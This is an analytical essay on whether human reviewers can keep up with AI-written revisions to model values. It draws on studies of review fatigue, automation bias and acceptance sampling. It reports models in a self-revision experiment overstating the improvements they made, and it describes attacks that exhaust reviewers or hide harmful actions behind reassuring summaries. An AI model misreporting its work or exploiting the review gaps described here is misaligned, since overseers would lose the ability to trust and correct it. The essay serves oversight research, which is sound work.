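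Watching an agent work, instead of approving each action beforehand, may well be a better use of attention, at least for code. An engineer who sees an agent editing the wrong file can stop it and undo the edit within a minute. Watching works less well for revisions to a model's values, because their effects appear only after training, and possibly only in situations nobody has thought to test. Reviewers therefore lose more when they skip the check beforehand on these revisions.

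Each approval also covers more work than it used to. According to METR measurements that Anthropic cites, in March 2024 Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take a person twelve hours. Someone who accepts the result of such a task with one click may be approving a day and a half of skilled work.

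### Which approvals are short of reviewers

OpenAI and Anthropic revise their written principles slowly enough that one careful reader could keep up with both in their spare time. OpenAI has published at least seven dated versions of its Model Spec: one in May 2024, five in 2025 (February, April, September, October and December) and one in October 2026. That is roughly one revision every five months. Anthropic published a constitution for Claude in May 2023 and replaced it in January 2026.

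Between November 2025 and May 2026, Anthropic put at least five new models into use (Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7) but published only one constitution. Google released its four Gemini 4 models within 36 days. These numbers are still small, and some of the models may be variants of one another, so the difficulty with reviewing finished models is how long each one takes to examine.

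The Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* (2025) that some testers had less than a week with OpenAI's o3 model before its planned release. Two years earlier, testers had six months with GPT-4, and one said that they found some dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing.

METR had far more time at Anthropic in 2026, eleven weeks, but its findings came out long after a typical waiting period would have ended. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers the models that Anthropic had on July 15. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. It published the review on November 5, 113 days later. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period could have run out eight times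 by then, and even a 90-day wait would have ended. METR was assessing the company's published risk report and had no power to hold anything back, so the delay was not a failure to stop a model in time. Still, if a well-staffed team with unusual access needs months to conclude that a model has plausibly crossed a threshold, an approver with two weeks will have to decide on less evidence.

A developer openly admits to a shortage of human review for code. The shortage could be worse for training data, but Anthropic's figures on its own automation don't cover how much training data Claude writes or how much of it people check.

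### Models that rewrite their own instructions

None of these records shows what happens when a model repeatedly revises its own values without anyone approving the changes. Stroganov (2026) tried a small version of this in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, using *system prompts*, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts. System prompts are easy to change because they need no retraining.

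Each of six models began with an empty system prompt. In every round, it read the current prompt, drafted new ones, and tested each one by talking with a copy of itself running on it. It then either committed a new version, with a note to its successor about what had changed, or declared that further changes wouldn't help. Runs normally ended after 20 versions if the model hadn't stopped earlier.

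Stroganov gave the models one of three instructions in each run. In "freedom" mode they could do whatever they liked with the tools, in "happiness" mode they were to make themselves happier, and in "improvement" mode they were to make a better version of themselves and decide what "better" meant. Each model ran three times in each mode, for a total of 54 runs and 3,727 test conversations.

| Model | Runs in which it chose to stop | Average number of versions | Test conversations per version | Drafts it rejected |
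|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 2.8 | 14.1 | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | 3.0 | 18.4 | 68% |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | 12.6 | 5.0 | 18% |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | 13.7 | 2.7 | 16% |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 of 9 | 17.7 | 5.3 | 44% |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | 18.0 | 2.8 | 4% |

Whether a run stopped depended on both the model and the instruction, but more on the model. Models stopped in 15 of 18 runs in freedom mode, nine in happiness mode and seven in improvement mode. GPT-5.1 always stopped in freedom mode and never in happiness mode, where its prompts, which gave permission to feel good, grew to as many as 2,800 words. Grok-4 always stopped in freedom and happiness modes, but in improvement mode it continued until it reached a technical limit at version 18 or 19.

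Stroganov let one GPT-4o run in improvement mode continue to version 101 to see whether it would stop on its own without the 20-version cap. It did not. The prompt stayed at 200 to 300 words, while about 30% of its distinct words changed with each version. Between versions 49 and 50, the model kept the same eight sections and changed the adjectives, replacing "Enhanced" with "Unbounded" and "Adaptive" with "Dynamic". In its note, the model claimed a significant improvement in empathy, cultural insight and ethical innovation. Grok-4 made a similar claim after adding the words "health literacy" to a list.

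Stroganov then checked whether such changes made any difference. He took test questions the models had written for themselves and generated answers under the old and new prompts. The same model, running on the old prompt, judged which answer was better without being told which prompt had produced each one. He counted a verdict only if it stayed the same when he swapped the order of the answers. For GPT-4o, none of 20 comparisons produced a stable verdict. GPT-5.1's new prompt was worse in eight comparisons and better in three, with seven undecided. Claude Opus 4.5's was better in seven out of ten, but mostly because its first prompt beat having no prompt. Gemini-3 Pro was no longer available to test.

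A human approver would have had 690 committed prompts to read, 243 of them from GPT-4o. Judging by the sample, those 243 would have taken a long time to review and changed almost nothing. Reading only the notes to save time would have misled the approver. The share of drafts that a model rejects therefore affects how many reviewers it needs, and a developer could reduce the load by choosing or training models that discard weak proposals before review. However, neither testing more nor rejecting more drafts guarantees that a model will stop. Gemini-3 Pro rejected nearly half of its drafts and still rarely stopped.

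The findings on values are reassuring but limited. All six models kept writing honesty, clarity and curiosity into their prompts, even over the 101-version run. A search of the 134 prompts written in freedom mode found no vocabulary of domination, deception or power-seeking. But Stroganov points out that he measured the content of the prompts, not the models' behavior. A model could become less honest even if it praised honesty in every version of its prompt. The blind comparisons did assess answers, but only for overall quality and one question at a time. The models also date from 2025 or earlier, and they rewrote only their prompts, whereas training changes the model itself.

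### The case that rounds will stay few

People could keep up without much trouble if progress slowed on its own. Anthropic describes three ways this might happen. The steep curves of AI progress could turn out to be S-curves, flattening as returns to scale diminish. Chips, electricity and connections between machines may run short before ideas do. More computing power and data might not produce the judgment that separates a great researcher from a competent one, in which case AI development would have to wait for a new idea.

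Some of the company's experiments support the sceptics. In one, agents given an open problem in AI safety closed 97% of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. But the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. In another, Claude suggested a better next step than the human researcher in 64% of cases where the researcher was about to take a detour. It did better only about 20% of the time when the researcher's next move was already strong. Decrypt reported that Google credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

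Anthropic nonetheless considers a stall unlikely, since none of the trends it measures has slowed yet. METR found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) treats this as one of METR's central conclusions. It extrapolates to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year, though Mowshowitz calls this extrapolation naive. METR's claim is narrower and, according to Lorica's summary, covers only the next year or so.

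Anthropic had just reported a bottleneck in human code review, but METR saw no bottleneck at the company. Both can be right if Anthropic is getting around it by hiring, automating review or reading less of the code. Automating review or reading less would remove the limit on pace without adding human review capacity.

Scarce computing power would also restrict some revisions much more than others. It limits how many large models a developer can train, so the sceptics have a good argument about finished models. Rewriting a principle or a system prompt, or proposing another batch of training data, takes almost no computing power by comparison. Anthropic says its staff already have far more ideas and initiatives than they can pursue. If training runs stay scarce, there will be more proposals for each one, and somebody will have to spend time choosing between them.

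### From code to values

The code records are good evidence that AI can make drafting much faster while people still read at the same speed. That should hold for constitutions and training conversations as much as for software. The eightfold rise doesn't apply to those, though, because it covers everything that Anthropic's engineers merge, from website buttons to training software, and the company doesn't separate out the changes that affect what a model values. Those changes could be a tiny fraction of the total, in which case a few people could read them all, provided that someone could identify them. Even a faster way of loading training conversations could affect the model's values, if it silently dropped the longest conversations and the model happened to learn from those to disagree with people.

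Changes to code are also easier to review than changes to a model's values. A programmer can test a code change, and if a bug gets through, something usually crashes and someone traces the cause. Claude's gains are best documented on tasks of this kind, and METR restricts its estimate to well-specified tasks for the same reason. No test suite can settle whether a model has become slightly too deferential. Even if better tests and faster repairs let a company safely merge eight times as much code, it could still have no safe way to approve eight times as many revisions to its model's values.

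## Rubber-stamping: experiments and cases of reviewers under load

When no test can settle whether a revision has made a model's values worse, a person has to notice. *Rubber-stamping* means approving something without examining it closely enough to find a reason to reject it. Few reviewers set out to do this, but a reviewer whose team receives more revisions every month has less time for each. If the AI that writes them is improving, a smaller share contain faults, so she can go for weeks without finding one, which gives her good reason to trust the AI. She also loses some of the skill she needs to judge the revisions, because the AI does the drafting she used to do.

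The software researcher Martin Monperrus thinks review collapses whenever a machine produces work faster than people can check it. He expects reviewers to cut corners, then check only for show, and eventually stop checking. He offers no data, but researchers have measured most of these steps separately, mainly in software, medicine and airport security.

### Less time for each item

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers whose method included reviewing their own work. After allowing for differences in ability, they found that reading speed still affected the share of defects that developers removed. At the recommended pace of 200 lines an hour or less, developers found nearly two-thirds of the defects in their designs and more than half of those in their code.

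So even careful reading misses a good deal, and ten thousand lines would take one person at least 50 hours. A company that sells code-review tools, whose results appeared on the software trade site CMCrossroads, recommended reading fewer than 500 lines an hour and never more than 400 lines in one review. The developer Mike Conley quotes a study in which reviewers who read more than 450 lines an hour found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. That figure is weaker evidence than Kemerer and Paulk's, because a fast reviewer who finds little may have had cleaner code. None of these studies gives a safe reading speed for training conversations or written principles.

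Hospitals have much larger records of people responding to warnings. When a doctor prescribes two drugs that may interact, the prescribing software shows an alert, and the doctor can change the order or override the alert and prescribe both drugs anyway. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025), in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, pooled the available studies and estimated that doctors override 79.8% of these alerts. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

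The usual explanation is *alert fatigue*, in which people respond less to warnings as they receive more of them. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) used three and a half years of records from 112 primary-care clinicians to look for the kind of load responsible. For each additional reminder per visit, a clinician was 30% less likely to accept any given one. If that held for every added reminder, three more would cut acceptance to about a third of its original level. Repeated reminders about the same patient also lowered acceptance. The number of patients a clinician saw in a year made no difference, and responses to new reminders did not decline over the following months.

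These comparisons are between clinicians, and those who get the most reminders may differ in other ways. Still, the pattern suggests that how closely reminders are packed together matters more than total work. An approver might cope with 200 revisions spread over a month but skim them if they all came in one afternoon, especially if many repeated what she had already seen.

### Faults that hardly ever appear

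In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers search for target objects in simulated airport baggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such decisions, separates two possible causes. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is how well a person can tell a target from everything else. The *criterion*, c, is how much evidence the person wants before reporting one. In the simplest version,

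miss rate = Φ(c − d′/2)

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(c + d′/2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A sensitivity of 3 and a neutral criterion of 0 give a miss rate of 7%, the same as in the experiment. Raising the criterion to about 1 gives 30%, with no loss of eyesight or understanding. Applied to 1,000 revisions of which ten are faulty, the same formulas give these results:

| Criterion | Faults missed, of 10 | Sound revisions wrongly flagged, of 990 | Total mistakes |
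|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (neutral) | 0.7 | 66 | 67 |
| 0.98 (gives 30% misses) | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 1.53 (fewest mistakes overall) | 5 | 1 | 6 |

The reviewer who misses more faults makes far fewer mistakes in total, and her colleagues will probably be grateful that she no longer holds up their sound work. Her higher criterion for flagging a fault is worse only because missing a fault in a model's values may do much more harm than a needless delay.

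*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets became rare, people became much more reluctant to report them (their criterion rose), but their ability to tell targets from non-targets (their sensitivity) did not reliably change. The criterion rose about as much for radiologists and security officers as for novices. The true effect may be somewhat smaller than the estimate, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

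Most of those experiments used targets that appeared in 2 to 5% of images. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied much rarer ones, using millions of searches by players of a smartphone game about airport security. Of the 78 forbidden items in the game, 30 appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these 27% of the time. They spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Even if one AI revision in a hundred is faulty, any particular kind of fault will be much rarer.

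Reviewers of values often have to judge matters of degree, such as where honesty ends and tactlessness begins, whereas a baggage screener looks for a gun that is either there or not. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments on judgments of degree in which rarity had the opposite effect. People who sorted items along a continuum without feedback widened a category as its members became scarce. A reviewer who seldom sees a dishonest answer might similarly start to count merely diplomatic ones as dishonest. When people learned after each decision whether they were correct, they became more reluctant to report the rare category, as in the baggage experiments. Reviewers of training data rarely get such prompt feedback, so their standards may shift in either direction.

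### Trust in the source and loss of skill

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated system's output instead of checking it. It leads people to miss problems the system didn't flag and to follow its bad advice despite contrary evidence.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists breast X-rays along with a classification that supposedly came from an AI system. They made the classification wrong for 12 of the last 40 images. Very experienced radiologists classified 82% of images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* cites older flight-simulator studies in which error rates reached about 55%, although the information needed to catch the mistake was available.

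Trust can also build up over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents in public software projects. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Their approval rate for human-written code fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient. The agents' changes had not become shorter either.

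The reviewers also wrote fewer comments, and those whose approvals rose most reduced their comments most. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of habituation. But reviewers with no objections have less to write, so better code would produce the same pattern. Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality and acknowledge that they cannot rule out better code as the explanation. Reviewers were still approving well under half of what they saw, so they were hardly rubber-stamping, but the rise in approvals is worrying if the code did not improve.

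Loss of skill is harder to study because it takes longer. The World Economic Forum article argues that oversight depends on practice, which people lose when AI does the work. It suggests that experts should regularly work without AI, as pilots have to fly without autopilot. The article is an opinion piece, but *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence. At four Polish centres, doctors working without AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28% of colonoscopies before their clinics introduced an AI aid, and in 22% afterwards. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. People who review constitutional principles might also lose skill once models do most of the drafting, though nobody has tested this.

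### People approving what AI agents do

The experiments so far mostly involve images and code. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny actions an AI agent proposed. In a typical case, a user tells the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

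Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests, and saw one of four kinds of approval screen:

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Those details, the user's restrictions and a full log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
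| The same facts, arranged to show their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

People who saw only a short description approved more than half of the unsafe requests. Adding information produced most of the improvement but roughly doubled the time per decision. Arranging the facts better seemed to help too, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be chance. When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved seven out of 30 with either of those screens.

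These volunteers had an easier task than a working approver, because they made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes and half of the requests were unsafe. If rarity affects such decisions as it affects baggage screening, people would probably miss a larger share of unsafe requests in ordinary use, where nearly every request is harmless.

Many people also stop reviewing agents' actions in ordinary use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and traced 105 of them partly to user review. In 80 cases, users had let the agent approve everything automatically to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt did not show what the command would do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have both named approval fatigue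 as a core vulnerability. It also mentions work by Google DeepMind on attacks that would tire out a reviewer or hide a harmful action behind a reassuring summary.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

In many US states, a doctor must review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, ProPublica, 2023) describes how doctors at the American health insurer Cigna approved rejections in bulk, and reports how long the approvals took.

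The health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to check whether each test or procedure matched a diagnosis for which Cigna would accept it. The system sent mismatched claims to a company doctor, who signed off on the denials. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes a claim. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials at once, without opening the patients' files.

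Cigna called the reporting biased and incomplete. It said PxDx was a simple sorting tool that sped up payment for routine tests, and that it did not deny anyone care, because the review happened after treatment. Patients could still have to pay for the tests. The company's better argument is that doctors had already decided which diagnoses justified which tests, so nobody needed to repeat that judgment for every claim.

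That argument depends on whether a patient's file could contain something the codes leave out. ProPublica describes a man who was billed $350 for a vitamin D test his doctor had ordered, after Cigna refused to pay. An independent reviewer later read his records, noted a risk of bone fractures and found the test medically necessary. The rule may have suited most patients, but his case needed someone to read the file. An AI developer faces the same question if it approves a rule for generating training conversations and then treats every conversation that follows the rule as approved.

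Patients sued Cigna in federal court in California in July 2023. In March 2025, Judge Dale Drozd dismissed some of their claims but allowed others to proceed. He concluded that leaving the decision to software would conflict with a health plan that promised that a medical director would make it. The ruling concerned whether the case could continue, so it didn't establish that the allegations were true.

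### What a high approval rate can show

The timings make the Cigna case persuasive. A high approval rate alone would have been as ambiguous as Claude Code users' 93% approval rate for permission requests.

Suppose a share f of revisions are faulty, a reviewer detects a share d of the faults, and she wrongly rejects a share a of the sound revisions. Then

approval rate = 1 − f × d − (1 − f) × a

If 2% of revisions are faulty and reviewers wrongly reject 1% of the sound ones, a reviewer who detects 90% of faults approves 97.2% of all revisions, and one who detects only 10% approves 98.8%. In a batch of 1,000 revisions, the careful reviewer catches 18 of the 20 faults and the careless one catches two, but their approval rates differ by less than two percentage points.

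Overrides of drug alerts are similarly ambiguous. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 alerts. But their two most common reasons, given for about 60% of the overrides, were that they would monitor the patient or adjust the dose as recommended. If they did so, they followed the warning even though they overrode the alert. Across the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed, the share of overrides that experts judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%.

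The best-known dispute of this kind concerns the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which decides in secret whether the government may monitor suspected spies and terrorists. In 2012 the court ruled on 1,788 applications for electronic surveillance and denied none, and critics called it a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, responded in letters to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2013. He explained that the government usually submits a draft first, and the court's lawyers question it before a judge sees the final version. When the court began counting changes, it found that its inquiries or actions had led to substantive changes in 24.4% of the matters submitted between July and September 2013, not including corrections of typing errors.

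Walton's figure shows that a high approval rate alone doesn't prove rubber-stamping, because a court that changes a quarter of the applications it receives is plainly reading them. But it can still miss important faults. In 2019, the Justice Department's inspector general found 17 significant errors or omissions in the government's applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign. The court had approved all four applications. Its judges hear only the government's side, so even if they read closely, they have little means of discovering a fact that the government leaves out. A person who approves training data based on an AI-written summary is in much the same position.

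Requested changes are therefore better evidence than approvals, provided that someone separates substantive changes from cosmetic ones. Time per item is useful mainly when it is very short. Nobody reads a medical file in 1.2 seconds, but a long interval doesn't prove that anyone was reading. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time between submission and review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because submissions spent longer in a queue, while comments became scarcer.

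For comparison, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how six people spent about four person-months reviewing a single published argument that a Gemini model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. They found substantive new problems with the argument.

Planting faults measures d directly. Airport security already does this with Threat Image Projection, which inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag and notifies the screener afterwards that it was a test. Screeners whose monthly results fall below a standard have to retrain. A developer could insert faulty revisions in the same way, as long as it removed any approved ones before the AI's training began. If a reviewer caught 18 out of 20, her true detection rate for faults of that kind would probably lie between 68% and 99%.

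Planted faults test only whether reviewers catch faults of that kind. This is a serious limit, because a developer can plant only the faults it has thought of. Some planted faults should also be patterns that are visible only across a whole batch, such as always recommending professional help.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

Forcing people to slow down mostly fails to stop them missing rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes to the search task, including imposed delays and searching in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was interrupting the work with bursts of images in which targets were common and giving people feedback on those images. This also led to more false alarms. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, reduced misses by letting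 people correct their previous answer. Some misses happen because people press "no" out of habit. A short delay or a chance to correct the answer helps with those, but not with misses that happen because the search itself is difficult.

Planted faults can improve detection as well as measure it. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of displays. The students found more of the real targets when the researchers added 50 trials with feedback, whether in one block or scattered through the task, and false alarms stayed rare. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, detection improved mainly for the kind the researchers planted more often. Planting examples of flattery might therefore make reviewers better at noticing flattery without helping them much with other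 faults.

Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tested whether planted targets are worth the effort. In Australian breast screening, two people read every image. Chen and Howe replaced the second reading with extra images that always contained a target, keeping the number of images per volunteer the same. Volunteers found more targets but also raised more false alarms, and the researchers saw no convincing gain in sensitivity. In the first experiment, volunteers also took 22.8 seconds to clear an image instead of 13.5, so they did much more work for the same number of images. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

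A lower criterion for flagging faults might still be worth having for reviewers of values, even with no gain in sensitivity, if a missed fault does much more harm than a false alarm. It would add to the load, because somebody has to examine every flag.

False feedback has a similar effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that misleading people about their performance can make them miss fewer rare targets. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerating people's misses made them report too many targets. Reviewers whose employer deceived them in this way would probably stop believing what it told them.

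Yu and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers so that nobody sees too much of one agent's work, and checking long runs of approvals, but they did not test either. Rotation might prevent excessive trust, but it would also give each reviewer less experience of how a particular model tends to go wrong.

The remaining option is to send people fewer items. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a hospital whose new system produced an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned it to show 75% fewer alerts, and staff became more willing to accept the alerts. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* notes that researchers have tried several related methods, such as ranking alerts by severity, but only at single sites.

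Microsoft wants AI agents to follow the same principle, so that people see only the actions that are uncertain or have a large impact. This works if someone can tell in advance which items are safe to leave out. The hospital could tell because doctors had reviewed the alerts and judged which had mattered. If a developer filters out revisions to a model's values because they look harmless, it has already made part of the decision it meant to leave to a person.

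## Sampling: what approving a batch from a few items can certify

Filtering requires a person or system to judge revisions before anyone has read them, which choosing at random avoids. Reviewers examine the randomly chosen revisions closely, and the approver accepts or rejects the whole batch based on what they find. Factories have used this method, *sampling-based sign-off*, for about a century, and statisticians can calculate how much assurance it gives.

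### How factories accept a batch

In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) set out to keep faulty goods from customers with as little inspection as possible. The US military later applied the idea to bullets, according to *What is Acceptance Sampling?* by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Testing a bullet destroys it, so an army that tested every bullet would have none left to fire. Reading a revision doesn't destroy it, but a team without time to read every revision faces a similar choice between checking a sample and checking none.

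A sampling plan consists of a batch size N, a sample size n and an acceptance number c. Inspectors draw n items at random and accept the batch if c or fewer are faulty. If more are faulty, the procedure in Dodge and Romig's *Single Sampling and Double Sampling Inspection Tables* (1941) is to inspect the rest of the batch and correct or replace every faulty item.

If D items in the batch are faulty, then

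chance of acceptance = sum, for i from 0 to c, of C(D, i) × C(N − D, n − i) ÷ C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Each term is the share of possible samples with exactly i faulty items. The formula comes from *Attribute Sampling Plans*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook.

Suppose an AI system submits 1,000 revisions, of which 5 are harmful. Reviewers read 50 at random and accept the batch only if all 50 are sound. The chance that the sample leaves out the first harmful revision is 950 in 1,000, or 95%. If it does, the chance that it also leaves out the second is 949 in 999, and so on. Multiplying the five chances gives a 77% chance that the sample leaves out all five, so it contains at least one harmful revision only 23% of the time. To have a 95% chance of reading at least one, reviewers would have to read 450 revisions.

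The *operating characteristic curve* of a plan gives its chance of accepting a batch at each fault rate. These are points on the curves of three plans for a batch of 1,000:

| Harmful revisions in the batch | Read 50, allow none | Read 170, allow two | Read 450, allow none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 100% | 55% |
| 5 | 77% | 96% | 5% |
| 10 | 60% | 77% | 0.2% |
| 30 | 21% | 9% | Almost 0 |
| 50 | 7% | 0.5% | Almost 0 |

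Dodge and Romig worked out the middle plan for batches of 1,000. They wanted at most a 10% chance of accepting a batch with 3% faulty items, from a factory whose normal fault rate was 0.45%. A sample of 75 with no faults allowed would meet that standard, but it would trigger full inspections of so many good batches that inspectors would examine an average of 340 items per batch. Sampling 170 items and allowing two faults lowers the average to 205.

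This plan accepts the batch with five harmful revisions 96% of the time, as it was designed to. For the factory, five faults in 1,000 is normal quality, and stopping the batch would waste money. A developer that copied the plan would also be treating five harmful revisions in 1,000 as normal.

Dodge and Romig also assume that inspectors never overlook a fault. If reviewers miss 30% of the harmful revisions they read, as the volunteers did with rare targets in simulated baggage screening, they would find at least one in a sample of 50 only 16% of the time. With a sample of 450, they would do so 85% of the time, instead of the 95% expected if they overlooked none. Even a sample of 450 contains only 2.25 of the five harmful revisions on average, so finding the others depends on inspecting the remainder.

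### What a clean sample rules out

If a sample of n items contains no faults, the *rule of three* says with 95% confidence that the fault rate is below 3 ÷ n. When a share p of all items is faulty, the probability that the sample contains no faults is about (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is close to 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

For 50 clean revisions, that is 6%. An approver who has read 50 of the 1,000 and found nothing wrong can therefore say with reasonable confidence that the batch contains no more than about 60 harmful revisions. (The rule slightly overstates the limit when the sample is a sizeable part of the batch. The exact figure here is 56.)

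Sampling is much better at measuring common faults. If 10% of a batch of training conversations are too wordy, a sample of 50 will almost certainly include some of them, and a sample of 400 will usually give an estimate within three percentage points of the true rate. The size of the batch hardly matters. A sample of 300 with no faults supports an upper limit of 1% on the fault rate, whether the batch holds ten thousand conversations or ten million.

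Finding a few particular revisions takes more reading as the batch grows. If five harmful revisions are hidden among a million, reviewers have to read about 45% of the batch, or 450,000 revisions, for a 95% chance of finding at least one. To show that a grave fault occurs less than once in 100,000 revisions, they would need to read 300,000 and find no such fault, which would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each.

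This matters little for wordiness, since nobody minds much if 1% of conversations run long. It is a serious problem for revisions that teach a model to conceal its mistakes from the people checking it, because a handful might be enough to matter. *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), a US Department of Defense standard, acknowledges the limit. It covers tolerated fault rates of 0.01% or more and warns that it does not suit products whose faults number a few per million.

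All these figures describe items that are individually faulty. Revisions that would each pass but are harmful in combination do not count as faults under any of these plans.

### Inspecting according to the record

A series of samples gives reviewers more evidence than the little they get from one. Suppose every batch of 1,000 contains five harmful revisions and reviewers read 50 each time. The chance that ten batches in a row pass is only 8%. On average, though, reviewers would accept 3.4 batches, containing 17 harmful revisions, before rejecting one. Whether that is tolerable depends on whether the developer can still undo those 17 revisions.

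Manufacturers use the results from past batches to decide how strictly to inspect new ones. Under the Department of Defense's rules, inspectors start with normal inspection and switch to tightened inspection when they reject two of five or fewer consecutive batches. They return to normal after accepting five in a row. If they reject five batches in total during one period of tightened inspection, they stop accepting batches under the scheme until the producer has corrected the cause. Reduced inspection requires ten accepted batches, few faults in their samples and a steady rate of production.

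*Attribute Sampling Plans* gives three inspection plans for batches of 1,201 to 3,200 items with a tolerated fault rate of 1.5%. Normal inspection examines 125 items and allows five faults. Tightened inspection also examines 125 items but allows three faults, and reduced inspection examines 50 and allows two.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) maintains the civilian successor to these rules. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) goes further in rewarding a good record by letting inspectors skip some batches. It says the switching rules protect the customer when quality falls and encourage the producer to keep quality high. ISO recommends it for records and administrative procedures as well as factory goods.

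A developer could sensibly borrow the rule about stopping after repeated failures, which moves the work from the reviewers to whoever can fix the model that writes the revisions. Relaxing inspection is harder to justify. ISO intends the standard for one producer using one production process, and a producer with several processes has to apply it to each separately. In self-revision, each round replaces the model that writes the next round's revisions, so the count toward ten clean batches should start again. A model that writes hundreds of batches of training data within one round could still reach ten. But a developer whose AI submits more every month would not meet the requirement of steady production.

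The statistician W. Edwards Deming explained why a good record on past items may not hold for future ones. His paper *On Probability As a Basis For Action* (1975) separates *enumerative* studies, which estimate how many items in an existing collection belong to some class, from *analytic* studies, which guide action on the process that will make future items. A random sample of this month's 1,000 revisions supports an exact statement about those 1,000, but no calculation from that sample gives the risk of being wrong about what a retrained model will write next month. Estimating that risk requires knowing how retraining changed the model.

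### Deming's rule: inspect everything or nothing

Deming also thought that, under certain conditions, sampling was the wrong choice altogether. A consultancy's newsletter, SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005), sets out the *all-or-none rule* from his book *Out of the Crisis*. Let p be the fault rate, k₁ the cost of inspecting one item, and k₂ the cost of repairing the damage when a faulty item gets through. Then

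- if p is below k₁ ÷ k₂, inspect nothing;
- if p is above k₁ ÷ k₂, inspect everything.

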